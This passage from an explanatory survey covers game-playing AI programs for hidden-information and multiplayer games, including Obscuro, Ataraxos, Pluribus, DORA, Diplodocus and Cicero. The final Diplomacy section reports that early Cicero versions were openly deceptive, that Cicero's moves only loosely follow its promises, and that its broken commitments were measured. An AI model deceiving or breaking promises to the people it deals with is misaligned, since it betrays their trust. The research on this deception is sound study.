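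These sets can be enormous. Suppose all the pawns have advanced until they block each other in the middle of the board, and each side has moved its other pieces around within its first three rows. One player's pieces can then stand in about 2 × 10⁹ ways, and the opponent may be unable to tell any of these arrangements apart. Together, the two players' arrangements make about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

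ReBeL's network has a related problem, because its input grows with the number of private situations the players might be in. Brown and colleagues expected ReBeL to be unworkable in chess variants with little common knowledge. *Student of Games*, published in preliminary form in 2021, is a single algorithm that plays strongly at chess, Go, poker and the detective board game Scotland Yard. It also organises its search around public information, so it is hard to use in games where little information is public.

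### Obscuro: ignoring what hardly matters

Zhang and Sandholm built a program called Obscuro on the assumption that deep levels of "I think that you think" reasoning rarely affect the best move.

1. It updates a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. The list contained about 17,000 positions on average and usually stays under a million. Because reasoning about all of them is too slow, the program draws a random sample of a few hundred.
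2. It combines this sample with the tree of continuations left over from its previous turn. It keeps the positions that are possible from its own point of view, and those that the opponent might still consider possible in any of them. It drops the rest, as though the opponent's having ruled them out were common knowledge.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium for the remaining tree with a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. The limits described above apply here too, although they come from the previous turn's rough strategy and not from a solution of the whole game.
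4. It extends the tree where the current strategies suggest that the play might go. One side follows its current strategy while the other also tries moves that look unpromising, and the two sides swap roles after every extension. Stockfish, the ordinary chess program, scores each new position as if both players could see everything.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until its time runs out, then chooses from the resulting mixed strategy. It considers at most three moves, and it randomises only if its calculation indicates that doing so is safe.

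With five seconds a move, the tree grew to about a million positions and looked some eleven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves.

Earlier programs for hidden-piece chess often made the worst-case assumption that the opponent could see everything. A program that assumes this can never bluff, because it expects the opponent to see through every bluff. Obscuro makes this assumption only for positions newly added to its sample. In one game, its bishop captured a defended pawn. The opponent could have recaptured but risked losing a queen by doing so, because they couldn't tell whether Obscuro's queen was guarding the bishop.

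Obscuro scored 85.1 per cent over 1,000 games against the best previous program, also by Zhang and Sandholm. It then played 117 fast games, at three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, against people of varied strength on chess.com. It won 97 of the 100 games that remained after 17 were excluded because of disconnections, early departures or deliberate losses.

Finally, Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the player ranked first in the world on that site, who had a night between the two halves of the match to study its play. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about once in 85 matches. This is fairly good evidence that Obscuro is stronger, but 20 games are too few to show by how much. It ran on a single desktop computer, while most earlier champion programs needed large computing clusters.

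To find out which parts of the program mattered, the researchers switched off one part at a time and had the full program play against the reduced version at five seconds a move.

| Part removed | Games | Score of the full program |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's evaluation, replaced by a simple count of pieces and visible squares | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| Limits on randomness when choosing the move | 1,000 | 70.2% |
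| Freedom to revise its own play in positions that only the opponent still considers possible | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Having only one side explore as the tree grows | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| Giving more weight to opponent situations that looked likely on the previous turn | 10,000 | 53.3% |

Much of Obscuro's strength therefore comes from decades of work on ordinary chess. Still, the version with the simple count beat the best previous program with 55 per cent of the points, so the new search accounts for part of the gain. Limiting randomness has a large effect, even though players of this game have to randomise, because the computation is still fluctuating when time runs out and some of the moves to which it gives a small probability are accidents. Extra time helps, but less and less. Doubling the time per move from a sixteenth of a second earned 56.4 per cent of the points against the version without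 the extra time, and doubling it from eight seconds earned 52.3 per cent.

An equilibrium strategy can lose quickly when positions are hidden. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves a side, all because one player hadn't guarded against an early queen attack. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these ten games are consistent with optimal play, since a player who always guarded against the attack would give up too much elsewhere.

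Obscuro's shortcut has no general guarantee. A position the program has dropped can still affect the right decision, and its developers' earlier version of the method has a known counterexample in which recomputing the strategy makes it worse than leaving it alone. They argue that this matters less when the strategy being replaced is rough, as it is here, and that a safe version by other researchers would keep the program too close to that strategy. The match results support them, but nobody has measured how much a perfect opponent could win against Obscuro. The program's strategy was typically within about half a pawn of equilibrium, but only in the tree it had built, which covers a small part of the game.

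### Stratego without search: DeepNash

Obscuro must be able to list every possible position. No computer can do that in Stratego, where the opponent's pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. DeepMind (2022) judged that tree search could not be scaled up to the game, and its program DeepNash, by Perolat and colleagues, played without it.

DeepNash relied entirely on self-play with regularisation. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes a three-step cycle. The program adds a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, learns until it settles on a solution to this modified game, and makes that solution the new reference. Each cycle brings the reference closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

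In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues, who later built a rival program, think this overstates its strength. Most serious players had already left the site, whose final ranking for the year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

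### Ataraxos: a learned guess and one more step of learning

The rival program, Ataraxos, brought search back to Stratego without using common knowledge. Its preparation has two stages. First, two neural networks learn from self-play. One arranges the 40 pieces before the game, and the other chooses moves and predicts the result. As in the methods of the previous section, a regularisation penalty keeps the program's strategy from cycling. Both the penalty and the size of the learning steps start large and shrink during training. Sokota and colleagues found that if they weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

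In the second stage, a belief network trains on games that the finished program has played against itself. The true identity of every piece in these games is recorded, so the network can learn to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has seen. It can then draw plausible arrangements at random, with likelier ones drawn more often, because 10³³ arrangements are too many to list.

During a game, Ataraxos uses the belief network to draw a set of possible arrangements. For each candidate move, it then plays the game forward from these, with its move network choosing for both sides, and averages the predicted results. In its match against Niemeijer it used 1,000 such continuations, each 40 moves deep, and took about 1.3 seconds a move on one graphics processor. It then makes one more learning update, for the current decision only. This is the update of magnetic mirror descent,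 described in the previous section, with Q(a) as the average result of move a:

π(a) is proportional to exp[(Q(a) + α log ρ(a) + β log π₀(a)) / (α + β)].

Here π₀ is the strategy the move network recommends, ρ is a reference strategy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its moves at random, and α and β set how strongly the new probabilities are pulled towards each. Suppose π₀ and ρ each give two moves the same probability, but the moves' average results differ by 0.02. With the values from the match (α = 0.002 and β = 0.02), the better move would get a probability of about 71 per cent and the other about 29 per cent. Ataraxos then draws its move from the new probabilities.

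The update works without a public belief state because the trained strategy already reflects what each side would do with every other arrangement of pieces. The search only needs to estimate how good a move is when both sides play that strategy and then shift the probabilities slightly, without reconstructing what the opponent believes about the program's beliefs.

The team's tests show that this reasoning fails if the update shifts the probabilities too far. They rated different versions on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning roughly 64 per cent of the points in a match. The move network alone had a rating of 2,095, and the full search raised this to 2,218. Replacing the learned beliefs with those implied by an opponent who moves at random lowered the full search's rating to 2,148. Removing the pull towards the network's recommendation lowered it to 1,733, far below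 the network's rating without search, because the search had learned to exploit quirks of the network that other opponents did not share. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a rough measure in Stratego, because random play compresses the differences between players.

Ataraxos played Niemeijer 20 times over three weeks in 2025, winning 15 games, drawing 4 and losing 1. The organisers paid him $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They also told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. According to the team's archive of the games, Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Twenty games is a small sample, but a player would do this well against an equal opponent only about once in 4,000 such matches, if the games are independent. Ataraxos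 also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship.

Players who studied the games noticed that Ataraxos's moves revealed little about the ranks of its pieces. It used some standard bluffs less often than people do, but made other bluffs that experts considered far too risky. It also seemed improbably lucky in always having the right piece in the right place.

Ataraxos's main networks trained for a week on 16 graphics processors and its belief network for four days on 4, at a total cost of less than $8,000. DeepNash had trained on 1,024 specialised processing units for two to three months, which Sokota and colleagues price at between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos also needed about one-thirtieth as many games, so the saving came from learning more from each game as well as from faster software. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's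 code no longer worked.

The same design worked in other games. In Barrage, a short form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network beat Niemeijer 26 wins to 21 on its own and 31 to 14 with search. Ataraxos also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which you see everyone's cards except your own, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game that pits one player against two partners. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the team hopes the approach could one day help people in business negotiations, cybersecurity and military decisions.

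Self-play without elaborate additions has also done well in a faster, real-time strategy game where players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid trained a program this way, and it reached first place among more than 5,000 players.

There is no proof that Ataraxos's strategy is hard to exploit. Its belief network models opponents who play as Ataraxos does, so its estimates of the hidden pieces may be poor against someone with unusual habits. The researchers tried to make the network more robust to such opponents, and the search is also pulled towards the trained strategy, which limits the harm from poor estimates. Because the search imitates a single learning step, extra computing time can improve its play only up to a point. Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing from the knowledge-limited search behind Obscuro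 to get past this limit.

Both programs also need the exact rules of the game. Obscuro uses them to list the positions that fit its observations, and Ataraxos learned from 163 million games in a simulator that reproduces Stratego's rules, even those against endless chasing.

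## More than two players: Diplomacy without messages

An equilibrium strategy protects a player in two-player poker, Fog of War chess and Stratego because there is only one opponent, whose losses are the player's gains. It doesn't guarantee that protection in Diplomacy, where seven players compete but also need each other's help.

### What the guarantee rests on

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, this protects you, because your opponent can only make you do worse by doing better themselves. With three players, an opponent's switch may hurt both of you and benefit the third player. Two opponents may also gain by switching together, which a Nash equilibrium does not rule out.

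In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm point out another convenient property of two-player zero-sum games. Even if a game has several equilibria and each player computes one separately, the resulting pair of strategies is still an equilibrium. This fails once players need to cooperate. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each can keep left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and get a point each. Otherwise they collide and get nothing. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would cause a collision, and so is both keeping right. If one person has learned the first equilibrium and the other the second, they collide and get nothing, even though each is following an equilibrium strategy.

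Self-play can't reveal this problem, because a copy of the program keeps to the same side. Chance decides early in training which side that is, and further training strengthens the habit. In their 2022 paper on no-press Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. A program that learned to talk only with copies of itself would almost certainly not learn English.

A third player adds the danger of an alliance. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a voting game that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, everyone scores zero. Otherwise, the two who agree get half a point each and the third loses a point. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, but a player who always chooses 0 loses a point every round if the other two always choose 1.

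Choosing at random does not solve this. Suppose you choose 0 with probability p. If the other two both choose 1, you lose p points a round on average, and if they both choose 0, you lose 1 − p. One of these losses is always at least half a point, so no strategy is safe against two opponents who know it and act together. Even if they don't know your strategy, they can secretly toss a coin before each round to pick the number they both play, and you will lose half a point a round on average, whatever you do.

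Equilibria are also much harder to compute with more than two players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) studies a tiny form of poker in which three players get one card each and bet in a single round. With a four-card deck, the best exact method takes 1.1 seconds. With five cards, each player still faces only 20 possible situations, but the same method found no solution in eight hours, and Ganzfried knows of no exact method that can solve the game. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is not proven to converge here. In these tests, its strategies improved for several hundred iterations and then became clearly worse.

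### Six-player poker: winning without a guarantee

The methods from two-player poker can still produce a very strong player. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Their goal was to beat strong humans consistently, not to find an equilibrium, since it was unclear whether playing one would be wise.

Pluribus learned its basic strategy through self-play with a variant of CFR, using no human games. This took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. The look-ahead method had to change more, because computing values for public belief states, as DeepStack did, takes too much computation as players are added. Pluribus instead looks a few moves ahead and assumes that each player can then choose among four ways of continuing: the basic strategy, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. If Pluribus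 planned an unbalanced strategy, such as never bluffing, the other players in its calculation could switch to the continuation that exploits it.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a correction for luck, it won an average of 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. A program that only broke even would do at least this well about 3 per cent of the time, so the result is good but not overwhelming evidence that Pluribus wins on average against these players.

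Pluribus also did well when five copies of it played against one human. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands and lost 32 mbb/hand on average, with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI (2019) later reported the same test with Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker. He lost 5 mbb/hand with a standard error of 10, so the result doesn't show which side was better.

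Poker allows this because the players can do little for each other. They cannot pool their chips or hands, and Facebook AI notes that the game gives them little opportunity to communicate or collude. Alliances of two against one, as in the voting game, therefore seldom form, and a strategy that is sound against each opponent separately is also fairly sound against all five. Facebook AI warned at the time that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

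### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy gives players many more ways to help each other, even without messages. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a program could master the message-free version through self-play alone. The program, DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), used no human games.

A player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn, far too many to examine, so DORA uses a neural network to propose a short list for each player. The program computes an approximate equilibrium among these, looking one turn ahead, and a second network estimates the value of the resulting positions. To find good orders that the first network overlooks, DORA takes a promising combination, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps the change if it improves the result. Random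 guessing would rarely find such orders. In one position, exactly two combinations let Austria dislodge a French unit, and the chance of guessing either is about one in a million.

The team first tried France against Austria, a popular two-player, zero-sum version of the game that keeps the map and rules. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and, after a correction for luck, scored 66 per cent as France, which is much harder to play. This was superhuman play, but another program, trained specifically to beat DORA, won 90.5 per cent of their games.

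In the seven-player game, the researchers gave one seat to one program and the other six to copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would score one-seventh of the total, or 14.3 per cent. The main human-like opponent was SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
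| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained from a different random start | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| A version that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| A version that began from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone DORA playing against six SearchBots did no better than average. If DORA were weak, a lone SearchBot should have done well against six DORAs, but it was almost wiped out. Each program plays well with copies of itself but badly with other programs. Even two DORAs that differed only in their random starting point could not play well together.

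The corridor game shows how this can happen. Suppose two allies want to take a province from a third player. Either ally can succeed by attacking while the other supports. But if both attack, their units block each other, and if both support, nobody attacks. An order to support must match the ally's move exactly, so an ally with different habits is of little use. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had led DORA to an equilibrium very different from the one people play.

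Departing from human habits does no such harm in Go. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, which rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study the new patterns. A Go player doesn't need the opponent's cooperation, so an unfamiliar move is at worst a weak one. In Diplomacy, a move that is excellent among copies of the program can fail because a human neighbour does not recognise it as an offer of help.

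### Planning that stays close to human play

A direct way to learn human habits is to train a neural network to predict the next move in recorded games. Such an imitation network picks up the conventions, but it plays worse than the people it imitates, because it copies their moves without doing their planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. Each player in the calculation tries to maximise

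(expected reward) − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the strategy the planner is considering, and τ is the imitation network's prediction of what a human would do. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / τ(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero if the planner plays exactly as the network predicts, and becomes large if the planner often chooses actions that people hardly ever choose. The number λ sets the price of being unusual. The Stratego programs used a similar penalty, but their reference strategy was not a model of people.

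For given strategies of the other players, the best choice is to play each action with probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp[Q(a) / λ],

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people choose action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, but B would earn 0.05 more, or five percentage points of the total score. With λ = 0.1, the planner chooses B about 15 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than people do. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B 94 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.001 practically always.

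A large λ gives an imitator that avoids some human mistakes, and a small λ gives a calculating player that uses human habits mainly to choose between nearly equal options. If people almost always choose one action and choose another once in a million times, then under the formula the rare action must score about 14λ more for the planner to be equally likely to choose either. That is 14 percentage points of the score at λ = 0.01 and 1.4 points at λ = 0.001.

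Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ in no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, the planner predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, a mild pull towards human play, it scored about 5 per cent higher than planning without a penalty and also predicted human orders better. DORA correctly predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders.

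Diplodocus, the program in the 2022 paper, made two changes. First, it draws a λ for each player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in every round of its calculation. Using a single λ would mean treating all players as equally attached to habit, but some people mostly follow convention and others calculate carefully. Second, it chooses its own moves using the lowest value, so it plays close to the best reply to this mix of players. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, so that its openings look more human.

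For comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues built a simpler program, BRBot, that just looks for the best reply to the imitation network. The network sometimes makes blunders that real people rarely make, and BRBot learns to rely on them. The spread of λ values includes opponents that avoid such blunders.

Diplodocus also used this planning throughout its self-play training, so it evaluates positions as if competent players with human habits will play out the rest of the game. The team trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with different λ values. In High's training, even the least constrained players had a λ of 0.01, which kept them closer to human play.

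### The tournament

The researchers then organised 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which. The researchers paid participants by the hour, not by results, so that nobody had a reason to cheat by teaming up outside the game. The ranking below covers the 43 participants, programs included, who played at least five games. Its Elo ratings also account for the strength of the opponents and the country each player played.

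| Rank | Participant | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins are one standard error, too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot. Two people had higher average scores than either version, but one played only one game and the other only two. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The results still show that Diplodocus plays at the level of experts and is far better than DORA in games with humans. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three named a Diplodocus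 version as the strongest, and all three named one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

### Why more computation would not have helped

Diplodocus and DORA learned in nearly the same way, by self-play with a one-turn search, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of human data. Bakhtin and colleagues compared versions with the same network design in games among a mixed group of programs. DORA, which used no human games, scored 13 per cent. A version that started from human games but could drift away from them scored 15 per cent, and one that also took its candidate moves during training from a network trained on human games scored 20 per cent. The two Diplodocus versions, whose planning stayed tied to human play throughout, scored 28 and 29 per cent.

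Longer training did not close the gap. Programs whose training did not steer them towards human play became worse at predicting human moves as they trained. A cooperative game may have many workable conventions, of which people use only a few. The rules do not determine which ones, so even a program with unlimited computing power would need data on how people behave to find out.

Some researchers have looked for ways around this. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a game in which two players try to pick the same colour. Matching on any of three colours earns 12 points, but nothing distinguishes those three, so players who choose among them at random match a third of the time and average 4 points. Players with no shared history do best to choose red, the one colour that stands out, although a match on red earns less than 12. A program can find such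 an answer without human data. But according to Bakhtin and colleagues, methods of this kind had worked only in simplified settings, and nobody had shown that they could compete with people in large games.

Self-play can fail in some games even when it uses human data. Ge and colleagues tested it in the voting game against two opponents who each chose 1 with a probability of 51 per cent. The best reply is always to choose 1, which wins about a hundredth of a point a round. Self-play that started from the opponents' own strategy, with a penalty for straying from it, still settled on always choosing 0 in at least 42 per cent of runs, depending on the size of the penalty. A simple learner that practised directly against the opponents learned the best reply every time. The example is deliberately extreme, because the opponents are almost evenly balanced between two equilibria, but it shows that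 a program can start with a perfect model of the other players and move away from it by practising against itself.

Later work has kept the tie to human play and reduced the computation. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on moves that piKL had evaluated, with an imitation network as its reference. They estimate that this took 1.5 per cent of the training data used for Cicero, a program built to negotiate in words as well as to play. In no-press games among a mixed group of programs, none of which searched during play, their model scored 23.0 per cent, Cicero 20.8 per cent and DORA 5.7 per cent.

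A program that has learned human conventions also depends on the other players following them. The version of DORA's method that started from human games did very well when the other players were SearchBots but failed when they were DORAs, whose habits it could not have learned from human games.

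## Negotiation and lying: Cicero and its human opponents

In full-press Diplomacy, players talk privately before every turn, so a program has to make promises that people will act on and judge which of their promises to rely on. Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, was the first program to reach human level at this game. Researchers agree that it wins, but disagree about how much its messages contribute to its wins and whether it plays honestly.

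### Bluffs and lies

In the earlier poker example, making one bet in three a bluff is profitable even against a caller who knows the proportion. The bluff depends on the size and frequency of the bet, so it works without the caller's trust. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Cicero, counts chess, Go and poker among the games in which communication has no value.

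A promise in Diplomacy costs nothing to make and binds nobody. Suppose Austria asks Italy to take its army off their shared border and promises to do the same. If Austria keeps the promise, Italy can use the army elsewhere and gains one supply centre. If Austria breaks it, Italy loses three. When Italy thinks that Austria will keep its word with probability q, leaving the border brings Italy an average of

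q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

centres, which is a gain only if q is above 3/4. For a gain G and a loss L, the threshold is L/(G + L). If more than a quarter of such promises were lies, Italy would do best to ignore them all, and lying would then get Austria nothing.

Poker has a threshold too, since opponents will call every bet from someone who bluffs too much. But a poker player has to respond to a bet, whereas Italy can ignore a message and listens only because honest cooperation would help both countries at a third player's expense. Getting caught is also worse in Diplomacy. A failed bluff in poker loses one pot and may lead opponents to call more often when the player has a strong hand, while a Diplomacy player caught in a lie may need the same neighbour's help on the next turn.

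Lies are rare in Diplomacy. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had members of the Diplomacy community label their own messages as they sent them. The senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5 per cent. According to Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, early versions of Cicero were more openly deceptive and did quite poorly, and the team then added filters to make the program lie less.

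Another remedy is to change the rules. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied Diplomacy programs that negotiate joint plans as binding contracts. Ordinary Diplomacy has no such contracts, so Cicero had to rely on promises.

### One turn of Cicero

Cicero has one part that plans moves and another that writes messages, and the plan determines what the messages are about. Much of its training data came from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included the players' messages, nearly 13 million in all.

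Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. A neural network trained on the human games uses the board and Cicero's conversations to estimate how likely each player is to give each set of orders. Cicero then applies piKL, the planning method from the previous section, which assumes that people look for good moves but seldom stray far from human habits. It runs piKL separately with each of the other six players because conversations are private. In an example from *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), Cicero plays Italy and discusses a move with Austria. France doesn't know about the conversation, so the calculation must not let France respond to it.

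When a player promises certain moves, Cicero's network assigns those moves a higher probability, and piKL then lowers it if the player would do better by breaking the promise. Cicero doesn't explicitly predict whether a message is a lie. In one of the team's test positions, Cicero plays France, is fighting England and has just proposed a truce.

- If England agrees and asks France to withdraw its fleet, Cicero puts the chance of an English retreat at 85 per cent. It withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
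- If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero expects an attack with a probability of about 90 per cent. It attacks Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast.
- If England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

Next, Cicero chooses its own orders. For each possible set of orders a, it calculates

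u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

and picks the highest. Here u(a) is the share of the final score that Cicero can expect, and τ(a) is the probability that the network gives to those orders in view of the conversation. The second term ties Cicero's moves to its words, but only loosely. Suppose the conversation makes one set of orders a hundred times likelier than another. Cicero will still choose the unlikely set if it is worth at least 1.4 percentage points more of the total score (0.003 × log 100 ≈ 0.014). An average player scores 14.3 points.

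The chosen orders become half of the *intent*, the set of planned moves that a message will be about. The other half is a set of orders for the message's recipient. Cicero considers only orders that the recipient might plausibly give and that a human might plausibly propose, and picks the ones that would help Cicero most. Cicero's own orders in the intent are the ones it currently plans to play, which is the main basis for its makers' claim that it is honest. The intent also includes moves for the following turn, which are generated by a network that imitates human intentions instead of by the planner, to save time.

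A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message to fit the intent. To train it, the team had to label each human message with the moves it was about. Some players had lied and others had changed their plans, so the orders they eventually gave were not reliable labels. The team therefore trained another network to infer the intended moves from the conversation, leaving out the 5 per cent of turns in which lying seemed most likely. They identified these turns by estimating how likely somebody was to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". Two expert players on the team judged sample messages for 126 positions and found 93 per cent of them consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version trained without intents.

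Finally, Cicero filters its drafts. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, detect nonsense. They rejected 53 per cent of the drafts in Cicero's league games. Another filter removes drafts that make Cicero's planned orders look less likely. In a small test, it caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan. A third filter estimates how the recipient would react to each of eight drafts. If the differences are large, it drops the three drafts with the worst expected results for Cicero. This stops Cicero from warning a player of its own planned attack, which Brown and colleagues compare to announcing "rock" in rock-paper-scissors.

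Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. When the negotiation ends, it plays the last orders it computed.

The parts have different origins:

| Task | Where the ability comes from |
|---|---|
| Predicting orders from the board and the conversation | Human games |
| Writing messages | Text from the internet, then human games |
| Deciding whether to write to a player | Human games and hand-written rules |
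| Detecting nonsense | Human messages and corrupted versions of them |
| Planning | The piKL algorithm from game solving, applied to the predictions learned from human games |
| Judging how good a position is | Self-play with a penalty for straying from human play |

The self-play took place without messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation, but it still improved Cicero's play. Against six copies of a program that only imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent of the total. When the team replaced the self-play values with values learned only from human games, it scored 25.8 per cent. Cicero's planning considered messages only for their effect on the current turn's orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

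### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and sent 5,277 messages. Its 82 opponents knew that the website took part in AI research, but not that they were playing against a program. The researchers told them afterwards. One player had voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but the others did not pursue it.

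Cicero scored 25.8 per cent on average and its opponents 12.4 per cent. Because the opponents share whatever Cicero doesn't win, a better comparison is with the 14.3 per cent of an average player. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league that had 21 participants.

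These results don't separate the effect of Cicero's messages from that of its moves. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave with those it had planned before anyone spoke. After talking, Cicero and other players coordinated better in supporting each other's units, though still less well than pairs of humans. In simulations against programs that imitated people, however, the score of each version of Cicero depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, and removing the intents or the filters did no harm. The imitation programs had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so any opponent that sent many messages could exploit them. Against copies of Cicero, talking more made almost no difference.

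### The 2024 re-test

To test the value of Cicero's messages, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues organised 24 new games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them that at least one opponent was a program. Before each negotiation, the humans entered their planned moves. They also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a suspected lie.

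Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. In that case, 20 or more wins would happen only about once in a hundred such series, so the result is good evidence that Cicero was stronger. With each of the seven countries, Cicero finished with more centres on average than the humans did. The gap was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and very large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

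The researchers also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries but only three, chosen at random for each game, could send messages. In 60 games, the three wrote as Cicero normally does. In another 60, only information about moves got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old human games. The three did best when only information about moves got through, gaining 0.2 centres over random messages (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France gained 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6) over playing Russia, the median country.

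This result shows that copies of Cicero gain almost nothing from talking to each other. It is weaker evidence about people, who may respond to a good message when Cicero does not. The researchers planned further games in which Cicero could send humans only messages about moves, but had not played them by publication. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, nevertheless draws a general conclusion in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He thinks Cicero is good because it trained on a great deal of play and can choose good moves, and that it struggles to be convincing.

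For the games with humans, the team measured persuasion and promise-breaking by training a program to translate each message into the moves it mentioned, then comparing those moves with the players' orders. A *broken commitment* is a move that a player promised or agreed to but did not order. *Persuasion* means that a player ordered a move that someone else had suggested and that was not in the player's original plan.

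| From | To | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Both humans and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8 per cent of their messages, but humans' attempts on other humans succeeded roughly twice as often as Cicero's. Part of this gap may come from the players' attitude to machines, because they could often tell which players were Cicero. Their guesses scored an average of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game, on a scale where 1 means finding every copy of Cicero without accusing a human. Because the players knew they might be talking to a program, the experiment can't separate the effect of weak arguments from that of reluctance to follow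 a machine's suggestions.

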